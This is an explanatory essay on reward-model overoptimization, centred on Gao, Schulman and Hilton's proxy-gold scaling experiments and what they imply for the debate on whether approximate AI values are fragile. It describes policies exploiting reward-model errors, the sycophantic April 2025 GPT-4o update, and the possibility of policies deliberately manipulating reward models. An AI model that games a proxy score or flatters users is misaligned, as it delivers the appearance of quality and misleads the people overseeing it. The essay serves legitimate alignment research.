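# Reward-Model Overoptimization as Evidence on Whether Learned Values Are Fragile

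## Reward models and how optimization against them is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's response a numerical score, which estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because some qualities they want from a language model, such as helpfulness or accuracy, have no formula, and people cannot grade every response the model produces in training. When developers push a language model hard towards high-scoring responses, the score keeps rising, while quality as judged by people improves at first and then levels off or falls. Overoptimization is optimization past the point where further increases in the score come with lower quality.

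Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on human-written demonstrations. They then collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, this way.

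### From comparisons to a score

The method starts from comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two language models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person's choice of the second answer is one data point.

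To turn choices into scores, developers assume that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams and chess players. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

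Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 2 would make it 88%, and equal scores make it 50%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and researchers choose the zero point by convention.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from people's choices. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's choice under the current scores. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. An optimizer adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The reward model is a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.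 RLHF depends on this ability to generalize, but generalizing also introduces errors.

The data are limited and noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

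A reward model can fit such data well and still be wrong in a consistent direction. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human labeler, but it was biased towards long summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, a separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A bias of this size matters little on an average pair of summaries, but it matters more once training starts to optimize for the highest score.

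### Optimizing a policy against the score

A policy is the model being trained or sampled from, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy before optimization, usually the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The proxy reward is the score being optimized.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy from its recent self. Both teams also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the full reward for a response y to a prompt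 x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy under training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more probable than it was under the reference policy has to earn that change with a higher score. The penalty is a form of regularization, a general term for any limit that keeps the policy from optimizing the proxy without restraint. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it partly to keep the policy from outputs too unlike those the reward model had seen in its own training.

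Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No parameters change, but the procedure still defines a new policy because it makes high-scoring responses more likely to reach the user. Each answer takes n samples instead of one. Best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a question-answering model with a web browser.

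### How far the policy has moved

Anyone who wants to plot quality against optimization needs a number for the amount of optimization. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the optimized policy from the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over responses y drawn from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For example, suppose a new policy draws from the reference policy until a response falls in some chosen set, then returns that response. If a response from the reference policy falls in the set with probability p, the KL divergence is −log p. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping about 37% of the reference policy's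 responses, and 10 nats to keeping about one in 22,000.

For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, the density at u is n·u^(n−1), so the log ratio in the definition is log n + (n−1) log u. The average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n, and so

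KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| Samples drawn (n) | log n | (n−1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples multiplies the work by sixty but adds only about four nats of divergence. Beyond the first few samples, each additional nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many samples, so reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples for every prompt. Best-of-n therefore suits small amounts of optimization. Reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. In summarization and similar tasks, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

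The formula is exact only if no response appears more than once among the samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at best return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The approximation is close for long written responses, where any exact wording is very improbable, but it can be far off for yes-or-no questions.

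KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, such as changing its phrasing, which raises the divergence without changing the score or the quality. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and it advises against comparing the two methods by this number. Divergence does give orderly trends within a single method.

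### A gold reward in place of people

The vertical axis should show how good the responses really are, which is harder to measure. The obvious way is to ask people. Stiennon and colleagues did so for a handful of policies, but their training data alone had taken thousands of hours of labelers' time. Fitting a curve takes many more judgements than spotting a trend. An experimenter needs about 2,500 comparisons to estimate how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's with a standard error of one percentage point. Measuring twenty points on a curve for each of ten reward models would take about half a million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in Stiennon and colleagues' whole dataset.

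Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by replacing the people with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons and treated its score as the true reward, or gold reward, for the experiment. To make training data, they scored pairs of responses with this gold model and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to optimize a policy against the proxy reward alone, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

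Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The optimizer searches for the policy with the highest proxy reward among those whose divergence from the reference policy averages at most K nats.

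A gold reward model gives the experimenter a ground-truth score for every response with almost no effort, but that ground truth is artificial. The model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and human judgement can miss what people really want, as when a labeler picks an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the synthetic setting leaves out this layer of error. They add that reward models may resemble one another in ways that a reward model and a person do not, so results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to real feedback.

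### The shape of an overoptimization curve

A typical plot shows proxy reward and gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. Both lines start at zero because experimenters set the reference policy's average score to zero. Proxy reward keeps rising as divergence grows. Gold reward rises less steeply, then flattens and in many experiments falls. The divergence at which gold reward is highest is the peak divergence. The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which gold reward falls short of what the proxy predicts. This gap opens well before the peak, so for a while optimization still increases gold reward, but by less than the proxy predicts.

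Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. As they optimized harder against an early version of their reward model, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage covers several different mechanisms and gives no indication of how quickly or how much the measure worsens.

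Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn high proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but the proxy is a poor measure of the policy's quality. His example from deployment is the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it. The update's training had included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update did well on standard offline tests.

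In the proxy–gold experiments, the proxy is by construction a slightly wrong copy of the gold standard, and the experimenter controls how strongly the policy is optimized against it. The curves therefore bear on an older dispute about whether a powerful AI with values close to but not the same as human values would produce a future of little or no worth. A gold reward that keeps falling as optimization increases could be read as support for that fear, while the rising part of the curve could be read as evidence that approximate values are safe if optimization stops in time. Both readings extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used short written responses and mostly kept the policy within a few tens of nats of its starting point.

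## What it means to say that values are fragile

The dispute takes its name from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His central claim is that the future will have almost no value unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. A goal system is whatever set of aims steers events, and metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Yudkowsky does not object to a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he expects a future cut off from human values to be dull. His usual example is a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips.

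Yudkowsky illustrates the claim by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible. He concedes that losing some values would not ruin the future, but claims that losing any one of several others would.

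Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not see a missing human value as a mistake to correct, because it would judge every possible change by the values it already has. His example is boredom. Any efficient agent explores for a while, because it may find something better than what it has. Once further exploration stops being worthwhile, most possible agents would settle on the best option so far and repeat it. In his view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of evolution, and an agent without that wish has no reason to adopt it.

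*Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI risk and rationality, separates fragility from complexity. Values are complex if no short set of rules captures them. They are fragile if losing even a small part of the rules leads to results that most people would find unacceptable. Similarly, dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the person wanted. Mistakes are likely when values are complex, but small ones do serious harm only if the values are also fragile. A photograph, for example, is complex but not fragile, because it is still recognizable after losing many of its pixels.

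### Deletions and ordinary errors

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged Yudkowsky's argument. His examples leave out an entire value, which is the sort of mistake people make when they try to write down what they care about. Models that learn from examples make different mistakes. Someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on photographs usually produces something that looks like a face. Grace expects values learned from examples to be wrong in this milder way and to do much less harm.

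In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a critique of the standard argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive having a component set to zero, which implies little about smaller changes. She adds that people probably differ in their values even after long reflection, so "human values" describes a region rather than a single point. A future decided by an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one decided by some other person. The danger then depends on how far from its target training leaves an AI, and how much distance is tolerable. Grace expects the distance to shrink as training data grow. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, since its real goals could be almost anything.

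The success of image generators in the face analogy is poor evidence about what will happen when a policy is optimized against a reward model. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas optimizing against a reward model is a search for high scores. The comparable search would look through all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, and critics of Grace's argument expect it to turn up something grotesque.

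Yudkowsky also says that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that the resulting AI creates "falls off rapidly" (quoted in Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism*). This claim about small errors goes well beyond the examples of boredom and consciousness, and it is the part of his position that Grace's argument most directly opposes.

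The same values can be robust to one error and fragile to another. Suppose the value of the future is √(xy), where x and y are the resources spent on enjoyment and on variety, and the total available is 1. An even split is best and gives a value of 0.5. An AI that gives enjoyment slightly too much weight, and so maximizes x^0.6 · y^0.4, splits the resources 60–40. The value is then 0.49, or 98% of the maximum. An AI that ignores variety spends everything on enjoyment, so the value is zero.

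Now suppose the AI weighs enjoyment and variety correctly but also attaches a little value to something worthless. It maximizes √(xy) + 0.01z, where z is the amount of the worthless thing. If one unit of resources makes one unit of z, the AI makes none, because it gets fifty times as much value from spending the same resources on enjoyment and variety. The error is harmless until the AI discovers how to make more than fifty units of z from one unit of resources. Then, with the same values, it spends everything on z, and the future is worthless.

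### Sensitivity to what, and by how much

In a review of Grace's post, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner describes fragility in general terms as how much the desirability of the outcome changes when the motives of those who shape it change in a particular way. Whether values are fragile has no definite answer until someone specifies the change in motives and the process that turns motives into outcomes. For example, altering the training of an AI that is still learning human values is different from altering the finished goals of an AI that maximizes them. An AI that pursues a flawed goal mildly may also do far less damage than one that maximizes it.

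Turner thinks that Grace and her critics often talked past each other because they had different processes in mind. Two people may agree about how wrong an AI's values are, but one will call value fragile because they imagine an AI taking over the world suddenly, with its values fixed forever, while the other will disagree because they imagine many AI systems under continual correction. Part of Grace's argument is that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its values faster than its influence grows. She notes that companies, political processes and individuals already pursue aims that differ from the general good, while law and social pressure push back against them.

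What counts as a small change to values is ambiguous. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a specification of values, which changes essentially one bit but produces the worst possible outcome. If a smooth, bowl-shaped function represents the values, however, a small change in its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly. The note predicts that, under plausible amounts of optimization, a non-trivial fraction of the approximations of the values that an AI might really learn would end in catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

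Carlsmith, a philosopher, defines value fragility in terms of two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them. Values are fragile if intensely optimizing the future for A's values will, by default, produce a future that B considers quite low in value. Neither agent has to be an AI. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible after subtracting suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They have a great deal in common, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith questions how general the argument for fragility is, because if slight differences were always ruinous, most people's values would be ruinous by one another's standards. He thinks many people would create a much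 better future than one full of paperclips.

His definition depends heavily on the intensity of the optimization. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty would act like an honest one in most ordinary situations. The two would act differently when a powerful search reached unfamiliar options that they value differently. Writers on AI risk call this mechanism extremal Goodhart.

"Low in value" also needs a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, set human extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. They argue that most futures fall far short of 1, because one serious flaw can remove most of the value. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future better than 75% of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9%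 scores 0.48.

A future can score low on this scale and still be one that most people would welcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which a hundred billion happy, free people live in the solar system, and point out that on some moral views it would capture only a tiny fraction of the achievable value. Yudkowsky's claim is stronger, since his examples are futures with almost nothing good in them.

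### Three claims that are easy to run together

An argument from reward-model experiments to the fate of the future involves three claims:

- A learned score is easy to exploit, so an optimizer can find responses that score highly but are bad.
- An AI's own values are slightly wrong.
- A future shaped by slightly wrong values is nearly worthless.

Overoptimization experiments most directly test whether a score can be exploited, which can happen even if the AI's own values are right. Suppose a language model aims only to write accurate, concise summaries, and a developer pairs it with a reward model that overrates length. The developer uses best-of-n with thousands of samples, and the highest-scoring summary is padded. This procedure exploited the reward model's bias without changing the language model's parameters, so it cannot have changed the language model's values. Reinforcement learning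 does change the parameters. Whether it also gives the AI the reward model's errors as values is a separate question, and some researchers argue that an AI's values are nothing like a reward model.

A score can also be exploitable even when slightly wrong values do little harm. Suppose two people disagree a little about how to weigh justice against joy, and each would gladly live in the world the other would create. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of one person's choices might still give its highest score to nonsense, because none of the comparisons included any. That failure would come from gaps in the training data, so it would not be evidence of how much the disagreement harms either person.

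Even if a future optimized for an AI's slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless, it would still need enough control to bring that future about before anyone corrected the AI.

### What each side should expect from the curves

The proxy–gold experiments supply the details that Turner asks for. The change in values is the error a reward model makes when it learns a gold standard from a limited number of comparisons. The optimization process is best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and the experimenter records how far the optimization goes. In Carlsmith's terms, the proxy stands for A's values and the gold model for B's. The error is also the type Grace had in mind, since it comes from learning rather than from someone deleting a component by hand. In the works discussed here, neither she nor Yudkowsky predicts what the curves from such experiments would look like, so their expectations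 have to be inferred from their arguments.

Some results would favour neither side. Proxy reward should keep rising, because it is what the policy is optimized for. A gap between proxy and gold reward should open, because selecting the highest-scoring responses also selects those scored too high by mistake. Gold reward should improve at first even if values are fragile, because on Carlsmith's account slightly different values can agree while the search stays close to familiar options. Both sides should also expect gold reward to fall eventually if a policy optimizes a crude proxy without restraint, since a doubter may claim only that approximate values are safe under modest restraint. A rise and then a fall in gold reward is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a useful test has to measure how large each is and at what point in optimization it occurs.

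| Measurement | Expectation if values are fragile | Expectation if approximate values are safe under modest restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at the peak | A small share of what optimizing the gold reward directly would achieve | A large share |
| Peak divergence | Too low for the most demanding tasks | Beyond what useful training needs |
| Fall after the peak | Steep, ending far below the reference policy's level | Gentle, or levelling off above that level |
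| Effect of a better reward model | A slightly later peak, then much the same collapse | A larger gain, a later peak and a gentler fall |

A peak gain of 1.5 points in gold reward is hard to interpret without a comparison. An experimenter could get one by optimizing another policy directly against the gold reward and stopping at the same divergence. If that policy gained 2 points, the proxy would have delivered 75% of the available improvement. Someone who thinks values are fragile could accept this result, since Yudkowsky's claim is about where strong optimization ends up. A very small gain from the proxy would be harder for someone who doubts fragility to explain, because the approximation would have failed before optimization became strong.

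Peak divergence matters because stopping optimization early solves the problem only if the policy is already good enough by then. Ten nats, equivalent to keeping one response in about 22,000, may be plenty for improving a summary. But a policy would need about 28 nats to reliably produce plans that the reference policy would produce only once in a trillion attempts. Someone who believes values are fragile would expect the peak to come before the policy could do work that difficult. Someone who doubts it would expect either a later peak or a way to do the work with less optimization, such as starting from a more capable reference policy.

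After the peak, the gold reward can fall below zero without the responses being worthless. Zero is the reference policy's average, so a negative gold reward means only that the responses are worse than before optimization. To test whether they are nearly worthless, we need another baseline, such as the gold reward of random text. A quick drop towards that baseline would fit Yudkowsky's picture. If the curve instead levelled off with responses that were too long but still accurate, that would fit Grace's picture, because the optimizer would have exploited the error thoroughly and still left most of the value intact.

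The effect of a better reward model is the most informative of the four measurements, because both sides agree that current reward models are imperfect. Grace expects the error to shrink with more data, and her argument depends on the harm shrinking too. Yudkowsky's remark about mutated happiness suggests that even a small remaining error would be very harmful under strong optimization. The rate of improvement therefore distinguishes these positions better than its direction does. Suppose the peak is at a divergence of 10 nats and a developer needs it to be at 20. If ten times as much data doubled the peak divergence, that would be enough. If it added only one nat, the developer would need ten billion times as much data, and better reward models would offer little practical protection.

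## The 2022 OpenAI experiments on reward-model overoptimization

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human labelers, which let them look for formulas describing how gold reward changes as optimization increases. They presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Aouad and colleagues, who used the same design with larger models in 2026, call the paper seminal.

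### How the experiments worked

The experiments use the same setting as InstructGPT, where the prompts are written instructions covering a broad range of language tasks. The policies are GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, which the team first fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human demonstrations. The proxy reward models are also GPT-3 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team left out two smaller ones because they did barely better than chance.

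The gold labels contain no noise, even when two responses have almost the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random with probabilities that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. InstructGPT's human labelers disagreed in more than a quarter of comparisons, so the proxy reward models learned from much more consistent data than an ordinary reward model.

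After the experiments, the team set the reference policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average. They also rescaled each proxy so that the gaps between its scores implied a realistic degree of confidence, because noiseless labels don't show how close a comparison was.

For best-of-n, one large batch of responses yields the whole curve, by a shortcut that OpenAI explains in its post on Goodhart's law. Suppose an experimenter draws N responses to a prompt and ranks them by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. In a random selection of n of them, the probability that the best is the response ranked i is

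C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights estimates the gold reward of best-of-n for every n up to N. The estimate needs no further samples and is much less noisy than one from repeated draws.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used PPO with mostly default settings. They set the KL penalty to zero except in one group of runs, where varying it did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

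The paper includes the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top response of 10 was the usual answer, a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The top response of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, and it was still the top response at 1,000 samples. At 30,000 samples, the top response was about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model was wrong to score the pothole answer above the sponge, but the experiment has to treat its scores as the truth. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

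### The fitted formulas

Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes in a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like a distance. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

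R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula expands to α√KL − β·KL. Each additional nat subtracts the same amount, β, but adds less than the one before, so further nats eventually lower the total. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the subtracted term grows more slowly because log d rises more slowly than d.

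Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different shapes. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they think it probably fails very close to the reference policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but this extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which needed an extra constant, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one. They suspect the formulas have a deeper theoretical basis, but they do not derive them from theory.

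The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β

The peak divergence is the square of this, α²/4β², and the gold reward there is α²/4β. (A chart caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

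and the gold reward there is β times this value of d.

The formulas also imply a point at which optimization has undone all its gains. Under best-of-n, gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the divergence is therefore four times its value there. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), where d is e times its value at the peak and the divergence is about 7.4 times its value there. These ratios do not depend on α or β. They are extrapolated from a fit, and Gao and colleagues do not report them as findings.

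The table applies the same calculation to other distances from the peak.

| Divergence as a multiple of the peak divergence | Best-of-n: gold reward as a share of its peak | Reinforcement learning: gold reward as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. A developer who stops at half or twice the peak divergence still gets at least 83% of the largest gain the proxy can deliver. Going far past the peak with best-of-n also requires very many samples. If the peak were at 6.25 nats, reaching it would take about 1,400 samples per prompt, reaching twice that divergence would take about 730,000, and reaching four times would take nearly 200 billion.

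It is much easier to go too far with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The square root of the KL divergence, d, grew roughly in proportion to training steps. If that relationship and the fitted reward curve both held far enough, a run 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would lose everything it had gained. A developer can reach the far end of the reinforcement-learning curve just by leaving the training running, even though the curve looks gentler when plotted against divergence.

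Neither formula can hold for arbitrarily large d. Both fall without limit as d increases, but the gold reward has a lowest possible value because there are finitely many responses of a given length, so the real curve has to level off at some point. The formulas don't show whether that happens at slightly disappointing answers or at gibberish, and a dispute about value fragility depends on that difference.

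### How well the formulas predict

A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves, so predicting new data is a better test than fitting existing data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately.

This was a real prediction, though over a modest range. Taking sixty times as many samples raised d from about 2.4 to 3.2, an increase of 30%. The fitted curve falls from its peak back to zero only when d doubles. The prediction's success is therefore good evidence about the curve's shape a little beyond the original data, but weak evidence about its shape much further out.

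The reinforcement-learning formula passed an easier test, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted α and β to the low-divergence part of each run and checked the fit against the rest. This shows that a good deal about the later part of a run can be predicted from the early part, but not that anyone would have picked the right formula in advance.

Proxy reward was harder to predict than gold reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d at high divergence, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well, and extrapolations underestimated the proxy scores for both methods. The gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore also harder to predict than gold reward.

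A developer with no gold model sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. To use the formulas to decide when to stop optimizing, the developer would need to estimate α and β beforehand, so it matters whether these constants change in an orderly way from one reward model to the next.

### Larger reward models and more data

To test the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and trained every proxy on 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies produced higher gold rewards and later peaks. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the team could use a single value of α for every proxy, so only β varied with size.

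β fell as the proxies grew, and the trend was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. The proxies span three such increases. The trend cannot continue forever, since β would eventually reach zero and there would be no overoptimization at all.

In the reinforcement-learning formula, a small reduction in β moves the peak to a much higher divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering β by a quarter, to 0.3, moves the peak to about 106 nats and raises the gold reward there to 3.1. In the best-of-n formula, lowering β by a quarter with α fixed increases the divergence at the peak by only 78% and the gold reward there by 33%.

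A lower β also makes the decline more gradual. Under best-of-n, for example, the slope at a distance x beyond the peak is −2βx, so halving β halves the steepness. But the curve keeps its proportions, so every best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks, however good the proxy is. In these formulas, a better reward model stretches the curve outwards and upwards but does not prevent the eventual loss. This follows from the formulas Gao and colleagues chose, and their data cannot establish it for divergences far beyond the ones they measured.

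The team also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, keeping its size fixed at 12 million parameters. For best-of-n, they tested every combination of data and proxy size. More data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. However, α and β did not follow as clean a trend with data as with reward-model size, and the paper gives no formula for them. Aouad and colleagues later set out to provide one.

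Reward models of every size also needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing, and optimizing against models trained on fewer gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially less data to pass the threshold, which surprised the team because it contradicted other internal findings. The team notes that the result may be an artefact of this setup.

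The threshold might have arisen because models trained on little data had not trained for long enough. To check, the team trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over the 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took as many training steps as the four passes, but reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold rewards, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training on the same ones.

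Gao and colleagues also asked whether a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons is enough to predict how well it withstands optimization, regardless of the model size and amount of data behind it. They compared the losses with the gold rewards from best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence that it is. If this held generally, developers could use held-out loss to judge a reward model before optimizing against it. It would also support Grace's view that a smaller error on ordinary examples means less harm under optimization. But best-of-1,000 is only about 6 nats, so the result is little evidence about strong optimization.

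### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy exploits a reward model's errors faster. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

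The larger policy also diverged less from its reference policy than the smaller one did after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. The team's tentative explanation is that optimizing against a reward model resembles updating a prior belief on new evidence. In this analogy, the reference policy is the prior, and a larger model provides a more accurate prior without adding optimization pressure on the reward model.

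If peak divergence depends mainly on the reward model, then a developer can get better final results by starting from a better policy and optimizing no harder. This is one argument that someone who thinks approximate values are safe could make in response to overoptimization. But the evidence comes from two policies, one five times the size of the other, and Gao and colleagues call it "very preliminary". They also warn that the trends could stop holding once policies are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

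### Why nats do not compare across methods

Divergence gave consistent results within each method, such as the matching peaks of the two policies, but not between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to obtain the same improvement, and its gold reward began to fall at a much higher divergence.

Gold reward follows a much more similar course under the two methods when it is plotted against proxy reward instead of divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger proxy–gold gap, so it needs a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n at first, but it later reaches a higher peak in gold reward. The similarity suggests that the rise and fall come mostly from the proxy's errors, because gold reward starts to fall at comparable proxy scores under two very different ways of searching for high scores.

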